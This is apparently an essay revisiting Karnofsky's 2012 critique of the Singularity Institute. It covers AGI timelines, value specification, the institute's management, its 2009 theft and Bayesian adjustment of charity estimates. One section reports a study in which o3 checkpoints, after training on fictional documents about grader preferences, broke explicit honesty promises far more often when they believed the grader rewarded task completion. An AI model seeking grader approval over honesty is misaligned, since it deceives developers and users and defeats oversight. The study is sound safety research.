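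Tallinn objected that Karnofsky could not simply assume that some better-equipped team would supersede SI, any more than he could assume that an asteroid would hit the earth that afternoon. Tallinn also gave AGI at least a 10% chance of arriving within two decades. Karnofsky found this reasonable and did not consider it a key disagreement. They disagreed more about the order of inventions than about the date. By calling AGI far off, Karnofsky meant that many revolutionary specialised AIs would come first, even if AGI arrived in less than 20 years.

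### Muehlhauser's argument without a jump

In his July reply, Muehlhauser admitted that the institute had given people reason to think it depended on a "hard takeoff", a rise to overwhelming power too fast for anyone to react. It had "Singularity" in its name, Yudkowsky had spent years arguing for a hard takeoff, and its research summary described the danger in terms of an AI that repeatedly improves itself. Muehlhauser said the case for working on AI risk needed none of this, and he gave it in four steps:

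1. Machines will eventually perform most tasks. People can copy and modify them easily, which gives them an economic advantage, and nothing about the human brain marks the upper limit of intelligence.
2. They will not necessarily do things that people like. It is very hard to get an autonomous AI to do exactly what its makers want, and even if developers begin with tools, they have strong economic reasons to turn them into agents.
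3. People can improve the odds. They can study the risk, learn to design goals safely, find ways to limit and control machines, influence which technologies arrive first, and help developers to coordinate.
4. They should start now. The mathematics may take a long time, developers may have little incentive to consider the social costs, AI may not be far away, and the change may be sudden when it comes.

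Sudden change is still one possible reason for urgency here, but it doesn't require a machine that rewrites itself. Muehlhauser described a "computing overhang", in which cheap hardware exists long before anyone writes the software for general intelligence. Once someone did, the number of autonomous AIs could go from one to 10 billion as fast as computers can copy a program.

The argument still needs all four steps to be true. If each had an 80% chance, the chance of all four would be about 41%. But the steps assume much less than SI's original scenario, and the reasons within each step are mostly alternatives, so a step can still be true if one of its reasons is wrong. The argument makes a good case that somebody should work on AI risk.

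Karnofsky, however, had already called reducing existential risk a promising cause. He specifically doubted that theory written in 2012 would fit the AI of later decades, and the four steps do not show that it would.

Muehlhauser replied that by a Friendly AI team he meant one that would become expert in, among other things, which kinds of research future developments were likely to make obsolete, rather than one that would develop a single approach blindly and hope it stayed relevant. He used Yudkowsky's phrase for such people, experts on "the consequences of mathematical objects for things humans value", and argued that any AGI would be a mathematical object with large consequences. This is close to true by definition, so it makes the team relevant to almost any future but is hardly evidence that a particular theorem or paper will be useful.

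### Three missions

Karnofsky answered in the comments by distinguishing three missions the institute might have. It might be trying to build a Friendly AGI itself. It might be developing a theory that others could use to give an AGI a safe goal without trial and error. Or it might be trying to reduce the risks from AGI by whatever means worked, which could include either of the other two.

He agreed that his third objection had less force against the broadest mission. But he thought the broader the mission, the more impressive the organisation and its team had to be. If a group offers one well-defined product, such as a method for designing safe utility functions, a donor can find out who else offers it, compare their qualifications and hold the group to what it promised. If a group aims to reduce AI risk in general, and for now mostly builds a community, a donor has much less to check and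 so has to be very confident in the people.

Wei Dai asked Karnofsky to describe an organisation that would pass this test, and to say how likely one was to appear within five or ten years if many of SI's donors set their money aside for it. Muehlhauser wanted to know too. Karnofsky's position was incomplete without an answer, because a high standard is useful to donors only if some real organisation could meet it.

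Under Muehlhauser's defence, the institute's case no longer depended on a sudden jump, but its record mattered more, and he had already agreed with much of the criticism of that record. The narrower missions also had some basis in the institute's own plans, so outsiders had not simply misunderstood it. In February 2011, according to interview notes kept by Open Philanthropy (2011), the institute planned to send someone to an AGI conference, hoping to make the connections it needed to build a Friendly AI team "down the line". Karnofsky recalled in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* that the staff seemed to see a real possibility of building AGI themselves, well ahead of any other group. A narrow mission offered a clear product and a broad one kept the institute relevant in more possible futures, but a donor could not credit it with both advantages.

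One weakness of Karnofsky's rule is that it concerns how much a donor can verify rather than how much good an organisation does. If the most likely futures are ones nobody has thought of, a group that keeps its options open is more sensible than one committed to a single product, even though it is harder to assess.

The institute took time to settle on a mission. In a conversation published by Open Philanthropy (2013), Karnofsky was still asking whether it should think mainly about building its own Friendly AI or about producing "public goods", meaning research that anyone could use.

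### Steady progress and one bend

AI has not made the jump that Karnofsky doubted. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score on it has risen in a nearly straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning models", which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Other models have improved by 6 points a year.

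Individual releases have been modest steps along this line. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 137 in September 2024, and the full o1 reached 143 in December. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 145 in March 2025, and OpenAI's o3 scored 147 in April. The largest of these steps, from o1-mini to o1, equalled about five months of progress at the average rate.

In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the line steepened around April 2024, when the yearly gain nearly doubled from about 8 points to about 15. At roughly the same time, developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a program tries things out and is scored on the results. One new method can therefore change the pace of the whole field, even without a jump.

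So far, the record supports Karnofsky's view of how fast AI would progress. A jump could still come later, for instance when AI takes over most of its own development, and an index that combines many tests may hide a sudden gain in one important ability. He was less accurate about the kind of AI. He expected a series of specialised systems, but the models at the top of the index are general ones that can discuss philosophy and write code.

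### Did language models make values easy to specify?

These general models reopened an old argument about how to tell a machine what people want. Yudkowsky had illustrated the difficulty with an example in which your mother is in a burning building and you wish for her to be further from its centre. A genie that grants the wish literally might throw her out of the building, because you didn't specify that she should survive unhurt, or anything else you care about.

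Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that GPT-4 had made part of this problem easier than MIRI had expected. MIRI's researchers answer such arguments by saying they doubted that a machine would care about human values, never that it would understand them. Barnett agreed that GPT-4 was no evidence of caring, but he said there was a third problem, separate from understanding and caring. Someone has to turn human values into a function that people can use to judge how good any outcome is. A machine might understand values perfectly and still lie about them or stay silent. GPT-4 answered ethical questions sensibly, and it generally did what people meant rather than what they literally said. Barnett thought it was therefore on the way to providing such a function, about as good as an ordinary person's judgement.

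Barnett supported his reading with MIRI's own publications. Nate Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called the scene fairly realistic as a fictional picture of AI. He also treated two tasks as critical: designing a process that learns the right values, and ensuring that the machine's search for good actions really uses them. Barnett took this as evidence that MIRI had expected both tasks to be hard.

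Rob Bensinger of MIRI conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected machines to use language so well so early. Barnett also found a 2010 comment in which Yudkowsky praised another reader's line that controlling the earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". If that had been true, good language understanding would have arrived at almost the same time as superintelligence, too late to help anyone prepare. Instead, it came years earlier, as a tool that safety researchers could use. Karnofsky had this sort of development in mind when he predicted that better tools would overtake early theory.

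One reader of Barnett's post gave a good reply in MIRI's defense, arguing that the more powerful a system is, the more exactly its makers need to specify its objective. A function that matches ordinary people's judgments of ordinary events can still be wrong about an extreme one, and a very powerful search may find the extreme case that the function wrongly scores highest. GPT-4's sensible answers are little evidence about such cases.

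### Learning to please the grader

It is harder to test whether a model cares about what people want, because a good answer can have more than one cause. In a well-known example, researchers rewarded a game-playing program for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to run to the right, and nobody could have distinguished this from seeking the coin until the coin was somewhere else. During reinforcement learning, an automated "grader" scores a language model's work. A model whose goal is to do what its developers intend will behave identically to one whose goal is the grader's approval, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

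Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They worked at Apollo Research, an AI safety group, and at OpenAI, and they studied versions of o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Their method had three steps:

1. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They then wrote a second set with the preferences swapped.
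2. They trained one copy of the model on each set, so that the two copies held opposite beliefs.
3. They gave both copies a task that could be finished only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest, and compared how often each broke it.

The documents described only what each party wanted, not how an AI behaved, so the model had no behaviour to copy. The researchers also avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model might recognise the test.

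An early version of o3 broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task rather than honesty therefore raised the odds of a broken promise about twofold early in training and nearly 70-fold later.

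The researchers checked the method on copies of another model, gpt-oss-120b, that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party each time. In 14 programming tests, later versions of o3 also sided more with the grader on trivial matters such as single or double quotation marks. When the researchers tested conflicts between two other parties, the model's preferences changed less during training, so it had not just become more suggestible. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the tasks they tested, and the trend was stronger on some than on others. The result is also not direct evidence about the o3 that OpenAI released, which did have safety training.

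They expect models to rely more on working out what the grader wants as reinforcement learning continues, because this strategy succeeds in many kinds of task. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more diverse training also makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, even if reward-seeking reasoning starts out very rare, enough variety in the training tasks makes it dominant by the end. This prediction needs testing on real models.

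The o3 result matters for Karnofsky's third objection because he had suggested that friendliness might be "naturally and subtly baked in" to a successful AGI project. He reasoned that programmers would keep whatever gave good answers, meaning the answers people wanted. But training can produce a model that is guided by the grader's approval, and a test like the one he described for Watson would not reveal this. The institute was therefore right that a machine can know what people want and be guided by something else. It had not foreseen how this would happen, since nobody wrote o3 a faulty utility function. The researchers discovered the problem by experimenting on a working system, as Karnofsky had recommended. His estimate of over 90% covered the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals itself, which an AI company now tries to measure. He could still be right that theory written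 before such systems existed would do little to make them safe.

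## Was the institute fit for the task it had set itself?

A donor who could not check the Singularity Institute's (SI's) work against past results had to decide whether to trust the people doing it. Karnofsky therefore devoted the second half of his 2012 post to the organisation's competence and made six complaints. He knew some readers would find this personal or mean-spirited, but he believed SI's staff would rather he told them the whole truth than spared their feelings.

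He also liked that many of the people around SI sincerely wanted to do as much good as they could, and that they cared more about being right than about being conventional or polite. He had a generally positive impression of Muehlhauser and of Louie Helm, the new director of development, but both had arrived so recently that he judged SI mainly on what it had done before they joined.

### Arguments and endorsements

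SI wanted to make people aware of the risks of AI, and Karnofsky thought a competent organisation with that aim would have argued its case well. He had read a large share of SI's enormous output and had found no clear response to any of his three main objections.

Muehlhauser agreed in part. In his July reply he quoted Chris Hallquist, who had tried to write about Yudkowsky's debate with Robin Hanson. Hallquist had filled the gaps in Yudkowsky's arguments with his own best guesses and "still ended up with very little". Muehlhauser said he had felt the same way. Until September 2011, people who wanted the basics in plain language had only an academic book chapter by Yudkowsky and the Sequences, his essays for the LessWrong community, which run to more than a million words. Muehlhauser had since written a shorter introduction, but he said that answering hundreds of objections clearly would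 take money and able writers willing to work for a nonprofit salary.

He also thought that the Sequences and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's novel-length fan fiction, had made more people aware of AI risk than a set of clear academic papers normally would. He may well have been right, but winning readers for a cause with a novel does not give sceptics an argument to examine.

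Karnofsky's second complaint was that SI had few impressive endorsements. He thought more eminent people should have been willing to support claims with such enormous implications if they were well argued. SI's supporters had referred him to Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, but he had found no statement in which either man agreed with SI's specific views. After watching both speak at Singularity Summits, he suspected that they disagreed with those views. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, which would be odd if he expected AGI to be catastrophic by default. Kurzweil seemed to think that safety depended on transparency and strong institutions.

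Muehlhauser conceded that this complaint was generally true, and said that SI had never tried very hard to get endorsements. He was more impressed that the latest edition of Russell and Norvig's AI textbook discussed the work of Yudkowsky and of Steve Omohundro, another researcher associated with SI, but left out "machine ethics", an older and much larger academic field.

SI's concerns have since gained far more support. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton (another pioneer of deep learning), Russell, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They endorsed the concern but not Friendliness theory or the institute. The institute's own backers still come largely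 from technology and investment. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists the Thiel Foundation, Jaan Tallinn, the cryptocurrency developer Jed McCaleb and an anonymous investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

Karnofsky treated SI's lack of endorsements as evidence of how well it argued, and Muehlhauser's concessions suggest that Karnofsky was right to do so. Treating it as evidence about the danger itself would have misled a donor, since many of the field's leaders came to share SI's concern within eleven years.

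### Feedback, rationality and success

Karnofsky considered the lack of helpful feedback loops one of the main obstacles to doing good through a nonprofit. A charity can survive for years without achieving anything, whereas a business with no customers closes. He thought SI should have made up for this by setting itself demanding tests, such as winning over impressive people who were not yet on its side, or developing some harmless innovation that outsiders would recognise, preferably one that would sell. He welcomed the strategic plan and monthly reports that SI had begun to publish, but nobody could tell from goals such as "publish more papers" whether it was failing.

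Muehlhauser replied that SI had often thought about commercial products but that most of them would distract it from its mission. He added that an organisation concerned with events 30 years away cannot get quick feedback on its forecasts. But he weakened this excuse by noting that the Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Bostrom's research group at Oxford, had produced many peer-reviewed papers and won some major awards despite having the same long horizon.

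The fourth complaint was that SI's staff and supporters seemed to think themselves more rational than other people without good evidence. Karnofsky had read most of the Sequences, enjoyed them and found little to disagree with. But he did not think they proved that Yudkowsky, their author, was rational, just as enjoyable essays on what makes a good basketball player would not prove that the essayist could play. He thought better evidence would be a successful company, a prestigious award, a clear innovation, or accumulated wealth and power. Yudkowsky had himself warned readers to be careful about defining a rationalist as anyone other than the person "smiling from on top of a giant heap of utility".

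Karnofsky expected this kind of overconfidence to do practical harm. People who overrate their own rationality may blame every rejection on the faults of whoever rejected them, and so never improve their arguments. They may hire only people who already agree with them, and trust their untested theories too much. He thought several of these problems were already visible at SI.

Muehlhauser answered that Karnofsky had misunderstood the term "rationality". He said that rationality in the cognitive science sense predicts success only if other things are equal, and he cited work by the psychologist Keith Stanovich to argue that the link is weak. He joked that inheriting a billion dollars was a more reliable route to success. Karnofsky replied that rationality was a strong predictor among people as privileged as SI's supporters, who had an education and didn't have to worry about their basic needs.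 Muehlhauser responded that the research had been done on privileged Westerners, and wondered whether Karnofsky had a different measure of rationality in mind.

Suppose rationality and success both follow a bell curve and are only weakly related, with a correlation of 0.2. People more rational than about 98% of the population would then, on average, be more successful than only about 66% of it. With a correlation of 0.7, they would be more successful than about 92%. If the true correlation was low, as Muehlhauser believed, SI's lack of wealth and prizes was poor evidence that its staff were irrational. But their rationality would then also have given donors little reason to expect them to succeed.

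Some of the disagreement was over how psychologists test rationality. In one well-known experiment, people spin a wheel of fortune and then estimate how many African countries belong to the United Nations, and the number on the wheel influences their estimates. One commenter asked whether anybody knew a person whose biggest problem was this sort of mistake. Someone might avoid all such mistakes and still fail at the practical matters that decide whether a project works. In SI's defence, another commenter pointed out that LessWrong members had scored higher on a set of these tests than any other group that the commenter knew of. A sceptic compared this to passing a multiple-choice driving test without ever having driven.

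Muehlhauser thought SI's staff were more rational than most people. He also admitted that they, himself included, had often overestimated their rationality, and that SI's leaders had many times been "pretty irrational" about developing the organisation. This concession matters more than the argument about definitions, because Karnofsky worried mainly about overconfidence.

### Did the community have to come first?

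Karnofsky's fifth complaint was that SI's staff seemed to spend most of their time on things other than Friendly AI. They wrote posts for LessWrong and taught rationality, and Yudkowsky was working on books for the general public. Karnofsky thought they published little for a staff of that size. He accepted that teaching people to reason better might eventually bring SI more support, but he thought that if this was its main activity, it was even more important to test whether SI understood rationality unusually well.

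Muehlhauser found this complaint "pretty easy to answer". He said a Friendly AI team would need at least a few million dollars a year and exceptional mathematicians who cared about AI risk. Until very recently SI had neither, and it had to build a community to get them. As evidence that this worked, he named two people the Singularity Summit had brought in. Tomer Kagan became a donor and board member, and the philosopher David Chalmers wrote two papers on the singularity.

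SI's history only partly supports this defence. *SIAI*, a 2011 examination of the institute's tax filings by an unaffiliated LessWrong reader, found that SI had paid Yudkowsky grants for AI research from 2002 to 2004. The first Summit came in 2006, and *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the growth of the rationalist community to 2006–2009. SI therefore tried research first and turned to community-building later. It may have learned from the attempt that one researcher was not enough, but community-building was not the first stage of a plan it had followed since its foundation.

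SI also had money for some research at times. Its staff said in a February 2011 interview, the notes of which Open Philanthropy published, that the visiting fellows programme cost about $15,000 a month. At that rate it cost about $180,000 a year, more than twice Yudkowsky's salary of about $80,000. The fellows did some research, and *SIAI* lists about ten papers and talks by fellows and staff in 2009, most of them on forecasting and machine ethics. The Summit brought in more than it cost in 2010, so by then it was not using money that could have gone to research.

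Some donors shared Karnofsky's doubt. A reader of Muehlhauser's reply asked how anyone could know that a donation would not just pay for more "movement-building", since people naturally turn to supporting activities when stuck on a hard problem. Muehlhauser agreed. He had been lobbying for a published list of open problems in Friendly AI since SI hired him as a researcher, and Yudkowsky planned to start writing it in August 2012. Karnofsky had enjoyed the Sequences, the Harry Potter story and the Summit, but did not think they were enough to show that SI could do what it proposed.

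### The theft of $118,803

SI lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, about 22% of its $541,080 budget for the year. Karnofsky thought a loss this large in such a small organisation pointed to a major failure of hiring, internal controls, or both. He was also bothered that SI had not published a satisfactory account of the theft and the status of the legal case.

Muehlhauser's list of reforms dates the theft to 2010, probably by mistake. According to *SIAI*, the institute reported the full amount for 2009. In December 2009, when the reported loss was still only $51,000, police arrested a suspect and Vassar emailed supporters about the theft. Muehlhauser himself called it the 2009 theft in his July reply.

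In its tax filing, the institute blamed the loss on a contractor, while Muehlhauser wrote of two former employees. In May 2012 he said that the institute had won court judgments for much of the money and would soon be in court again over the rest. By July it had judgments against both people for the full amount, but it had recovered only "several thousand dollars", less than a tenth of the loss.

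SI disclosed the theft. Yudkowsky said the board had expected donors to punish the institute for reporting it, but had decided to report it anyway. Board members did not want a secret that somebody could expose, and they felt they owed donors honesty. He had also read that a typical embezzler moves through many nonprofits before one accepts the embarrassment of prosecuting. Muehlhauser knew of another charity that had suffered a larger theft and told nobody. These are good reasons to credit SI with honesty, but they do not answer the complaint about its controls. One reader also suspected that the partial disclosure had done harm, because outsiders had to guess what had happened and what SI had done about it.

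The institute's accounts had other weaknesses. Its 2006 filing gave an opening balance of $95,105, although the previous year's figures implied $165,284. *SIAI* concludes that the institute probably left most of its programme expenses out of one part of the 2005 form and that no money was missing. After the theft, the institute consolidated its bank accounts so that it had fewer to watch. At least three employees now checked them regularly, as did a treasurer who was neither on the staff nor on the board.

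A reader reported that a friend studying accounting would never give to an organisation without audited accounts. Muehlhauser replied that SI first had to hire a bookkeeper to put its books in order, and that California required audits only of charities receiving $2 million a year, more than SI received. The institute later published an independent accountant's review for 2012, which MIRI lists among its financial reports. A review is less thorough than an audit, but it gave donors more assurance than they had before.

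### The reforms of 2011 and 2012

In his May comment, Muehlhauser answered many of the complaints by comparing SI before and after September 2011, when it hired him and Helm. Some of the main changes were:

| | Before September 2011 | By May 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Donor database | None, or a badly broken one | A comprehensive one |
| Strategic plan | None | One with input from all staff and the board's approval |
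| Public reporting | Very little | Monthly progress reports and three rounds of questions and answers |
| Bookkeeping | SI ignored its accountant's recommendations | SI was adopting them and looking for a bookkeeper |
| Management | Very little supervision of staff and projects | Muehlhauser monitored all projects and met each employee regularly |
| Research problems | No list of what SI was working on | A long list with references |
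| Peer-reviewed publications | Very few | More due in 2012 than in all earlier years combined |

He claimed only that SI was "finally reaching a 'basic' level of organizational function". Many of the papers he listed had yet to appear. He also gave credit to Amy Willey, whom SI had hired in December 2009. She introduced monthly board meetings and financial reports in 2010, so the improvement began before he arrived and then sped up.

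The reforms addressed Karnofsky's objections about accounts and transparency better than his objections about results. A donor database helps an institute raise money, and supervision helps it finish projects, but neither is evidence that its research is good. Donors would have to wait for the papers to judge the research.

SI disputed few of the complaints about how it was run. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, a LessWrong post, reproduced this part of the criticism for separate discussion. One commenter thought the points had been "bubbling beneath the surface" of the community for some time and doubted that they would change many minds. But another, who came to LessWrong mostly for the philosophy and cognitive science, had often heard there that SI was a good place to donate, and found the criticism very persuasive.

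### Money or competence?

Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser argued in public, under Karnofsky's post, about why SI had not made so many improvements in the previous eleven years if it could make them in eight months. Yudkowsky wrote that the improvements "would not and could not have happened" without more money than SI had received in earlier years.

Muehlhauser, SI's executive director, disagreed. He had written the list of research problems in 16 hours, and several of the new websites and bibliographies had taken him 10 to 25 hours each. Work logs, progress reports and staff dinners cost very little. Other improvements cost less than things SI had already paid for, such as Ben Goertzel's AGI research and flats in downtown Berkeley for the visiting fellows.

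Yudkowsky answered with a short list of things that had cost money, including Willey, Muehlhauser, Helm and "trying things until something worked". Muehlhauser replied that a reasonably rational person does not just try things until something works. He had no management experience, but for almost every problem he had read what the experts advised, consulted people who had solved it before, and done what they said. Much of what SI lacked was in *Nonprofit Kit for Dummies*. When he telephoned SI's advisers after his appointment, most of them told him that nobody from SI had ever asked for their advice. This made him want to say that SI had tested "every method except the method of trying". He concluded that the obstacle had been "a gap in general rationality" rather than money. He also recalled that as an intern he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that anyone donate.

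Yudkowsky then explained that he had not meant to blame everything on a lack of funds. He had known that he could not run the organisation, and had relied on others to do it while he spent a year on Friendly AI research and wrote the Sequences, but they had not succeeded either. SI had survived long enough to find Muehlhauser only because it had enough money to take risks, such as paying him to stay before anyone knew he would become executive director. On this reading, the two accounts are compatible, because money kept SI alive and let it take risks on people, while most of the reforms needed someone to carry them out.

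Staff had read the standard advice, but that had not been enough. Yudkowsky said he had read *Nonprofit Kit for Dummies* when he was founding the institute. Another insider remembered that Anna Salamon, who managed the fellows programme, had studied beginners' guides to management and productivity. The same person said staff had spent between 400 and 1,800 hours on several attempts at a strategy document and abandoned each one because it was taking too long. Staff were too exhausted by existing problems to look for new ones, and hoped that somebody better suited would notice the new ones.

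This insider also said that SI had partly intended the fellows programme to find replacements for its own managers. A colleague doubted this, because the programme's points system gave no credit for improving the organisation. The colleague also recalled being told, after first offering to help run SI for free, that someone so competent should do something more useful, such as starting another business. If that recollection is accurate, SI undervalued administrative skill.

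David Gerard, who had seen several charities from the inside, thought SI was quite normal. The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikimedia UK and a music industry association in Western Australia had all started as groups of enthusiasts and taken years to become professionally run organisations, and the people involved always felt stupid afterwards. This is a fair defence against the charge of exceptional incompetence, but a poor one for a group that believed its members reasoned exceptionally well.

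### Was it fair to judge the people?

Karnofsky had a general reason to be strict about competence. People estimating what an organisation might achieve tend to compare it with organisations whose achievements they know about, which are mostly the successful ones. He called this an implicit "survivorship bias", and wrote that he would have been extremely wary of a weak organisation even if he had fully accepted its mission and known of no other group working on it.

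Investors also judge the people behind a new company, and universities judge young researchers. This is unfair only if the evidence concerns the wrong abilities. Yudkowsky wrote that choosing good mathematical problems was not "in any way shape or form" the same skill as managing a nonprofit, and that he had never claimed to be good at managing people. A missing donor database is poor evidence about anybody's mathematical ability, but it is better evidence about what would happen to a donation, which was Karnofsky's main concern as an evaluator of charities.

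A commenter under Karnofsky's post suggested that SI's poor management was a reason to doubt its views on AI. The commenter argued that nonprofit management has real experts and basic textbooks, which SI had ignored, and asked how likely it was that SI had again failed to learn the basics when it disagreed with mainstream AI researchers. Another commenter doubted that the two kinds of neglect were closely related. The suspicion was reasonable to investigate, but poor management alone could not show that SI had neglected AI research, because people often study the subject they care about and neglect administration.

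Donors could have tested the institute's fitness for its task by looking at its technical work. Its "major public technical breakthrough", according to Muehlhauser, was Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, which concerns how an agent should choose when others can predict its choices. Karnofsky counted publications and looked for prizes, but he did not assess this theory in his post. SI was partly at fault, because by May 2012 it still had no account of the theory that most researchers in the field could follow, and it had only recently contracted the philosopher Rachael Briggs to write one.

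## Would a donation have reduced the risk?

A donor could accept most of Karnofsky's criticism of the Singularity Institute (SI) and still want to give. Supporters often told him that even if the institute's arguments were weak and its staff less capable than ideal, its goal was so important that a tiny probability of success made it a good investment. Karnofsky called this a form of Pascal's mugging. He thought the issue explained many of the differences between supporters of GiveWell's top charities and supporters of SI.

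The name comes from a thought experiment of Yudkowsky's. A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to harm an enormous number of people. The threat is almost certainly empty, but if the decision depends only on the probability multiplied by the harm, the stranger can overcome any doubt by naming a larger number. Someone who puts the chance at one in a trillion and hears a threat to kill 1,000 trillion people has to weigh 1,000 expected deaths against five dollars. Yudkowsky thought paying was a mistake. He and Vassar agreed with Karnofsky that a tiny chance of success was no reason to support SI.

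### The Bayesian adjustment

Karnofsky had explained his objection nine months earlier, in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He objected to donors who reasoned that they could take a very rough estimate at face value because it seemed as likely to be too low as too high. He had no objection to doing as much good as possible on average.

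One of his examples was a choice between a new restaurant, with three reviews averaging 5 stars, and an older one, with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one more. BeerAdvocate, a beer-ranking website, adjusts for small numbers of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer's real ones, all at the site's average score, then 3.66. By the same rule, the new restaurant would score 3.97 and the older one 4.70.

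Charities have no reviews to count, so Karnofsky used a more general method, for which Amodei worked out the mathematics. It combines an estimate with a "prior", which is what the donor expected before seeing the estimate:

1. Let *v* be the true value of a gift, on a scale where an average gift scores 0. The donor's prior for *v* is a bell curve centred on 0 with standard deviation *s*.
2. The estimate *X* equals *v* plus an error. The error also follows a bell curve centred on 0, with standard deviation *e*.
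3. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a belief on new evidence, tells the donor to multiply the two curves. The probability of each *v* is then proportional to exp(−*v*²/2*s*²) × exp(−(*X* − *v*)²/2*e*²).
4. The product is another bell curve. Its centre is the *v* that makes *v*²/*s*² + (*X* − *v*)²/*e*² as small as possible, which happens when *v*/*s*² = (*X* − *v*)/*e*².
5. Solving for *v* gives the adjusted estimate, *X* × *s*²/(*s*² + *e*²).

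The adjusted estimate is therefore the raw one multiplied by the prior's share of the total variance. With a prior deviation of 1, some results are:

| Raw estimate | Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | about 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | about 0.001 |

In the last two rows the error is as large as the estimate, which is how Karnofsky modeled a guess that could easily be worthless. The adjusted value is then *X*/(*X*² + 1). It peaks at 0.5 when *X* is 1 and falls as the claim gets larger, so a mugger who threatens more people becomes less persuasive.

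Karnofsky used this result against a common defence of gifts with a tiny chance of success. A donor might assume that an estimate of 1,000 is 99.99% likely to be completely wrong, and so value the gift at 0.01% of 1,000, or 0.1. That is 100 times the adjusted value in the table, even though the donor's discount seems cautious.

Better evidence weakens the adjustment. In November 2011, GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* considered *K* independent estimates that all agree, each as rough as before. The highest possible adjusted value is then half the square root of *K*, which is 0.5 for one estimate and 5 for 100. Karnofsky concluded that when information is poor, a donor should examine a charity from many angles before trying to calculate its value more exactly. SI had few results to examine in this way, so an enormous estimate of its value could count for very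 little.

He presented the model as an illustration of his views and trusted his intuitions more than the formula. In a comment on the August post, Amodei described the objection as practical. He wrote that maximising expected value might be the right goal in principle, but that explicit calculations were usually too hard to get right and rules of thumb often worked better.

### How thin are the tails?

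The most damaging criticism was that the bell curve's "tails", the parts far from the centre, thin out extremely fast. Carl Shulman, who later helped Muehlhauser outline a paper on AI risk, pointed out in the comments under the November post that under a normal prior, a charity has only a one in tens of thousands chance of being more than four standard deviations better than the median. At seven standard deviations, the chance is one in hundreds of billions. Yet vaccination in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving charity does in rich ones. Someone who really held this prior could not believe, even in hindsight, that eradicating smallpox had done much more good than an ordinary project.

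Shulman also argued that the prior leads to an absurd conclusion, and called this the "Charity Doomsday Argument". Astronomers had tracked 90% of the asteroids large enough to cause a disaster like the one that killed the dinosaurs, for a few million dollars a year. If humanity has a long future, that work was immensely valuable, because it helped protect everyone who will ever live. But the prior practically rules out gifts that valuable, so it implies that humanity almost certainly has no long future. Nobody should be able to learn that just by thinking about charities.

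Karnofsky agreed that a normal prior was unrealistic if value was measured in lives saved. He had chosen it to keep the mathematics simple, and he thought a log-normal prior, in which the logarithm of a charity's value follows a bell curve, was quite defensible. The change makes a large difference in some cases. Suppose one standard deviation is a factor of ten for both the prior and the error, and a donor estimates that a charity is 1,000 times as good as the typical one. After adjustment, the median is about 32 times the value of the typical charity, and the mean is about 120 times. Even after such a heavy discount, the donor would have an excellent reason to give.

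The strange decline in the formula also depends on how fast the error grows with the estimate. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the donors' organisation Giving What We Can, doubted that the error should grow as fast as the estimate, and suggested the estimate's square root as one alternative. The adjusted value would then be *X*/(1 + *X*), which keeps rising towards 1. Karnofsky answered that for a back-of-the-envelope guess, the chance that the charity is really no better than average should stay about the same however large the guess is, which requires the error to grow in proportion to the guess.

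Karnofsky thought the choice of curve mattered less than whether the probability of having at least a certain impact falls faster than the impact rises. If it does, he expected his broad conclusions to hold, though he admitted that he had not proved this. If it does not, larger promises count for more, and the mugger's argument succeeds. Lewis (2014), in *Expected value estimates you can take (somewhat) literally*, proposed a geometric way to calculate how far an estimate should shrink, and took the result as support for GiveWell's scepticism and for research that makes estimates more accurate.

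### The reply that Muehlhauser promised

In July 2012 Muehlhauser announced that Steven Kaas would write a post on the problems with Karnofsky's argument. The post appeared in 2013 with funding from the institute, by then renamed MIRI. Karnofsky and others gave feedback on it.

In *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, Kaas (2013) began by granting the logic of Bayesian adjustment. He imagined a charity that wants to invent "metawidgets", which have a 49.99% chance of being worth nothing, a 50% chance of being worth 1 and a 0.01% chance of being worth 100. Their expected value is 0.51, nearly all of it from the 50% chance of being worth 1. An analysis then gives their value as 100. Half the time the analysis gives the right answer, and otherwise it gives one of the three values at random, so a result of 100 is four times as likely when it is true as when it is false.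 The expected value after the analysis is still only about 0.54, because a value of 100 was so unlikely at the start that fairly good evidence hardly changes the estimate.

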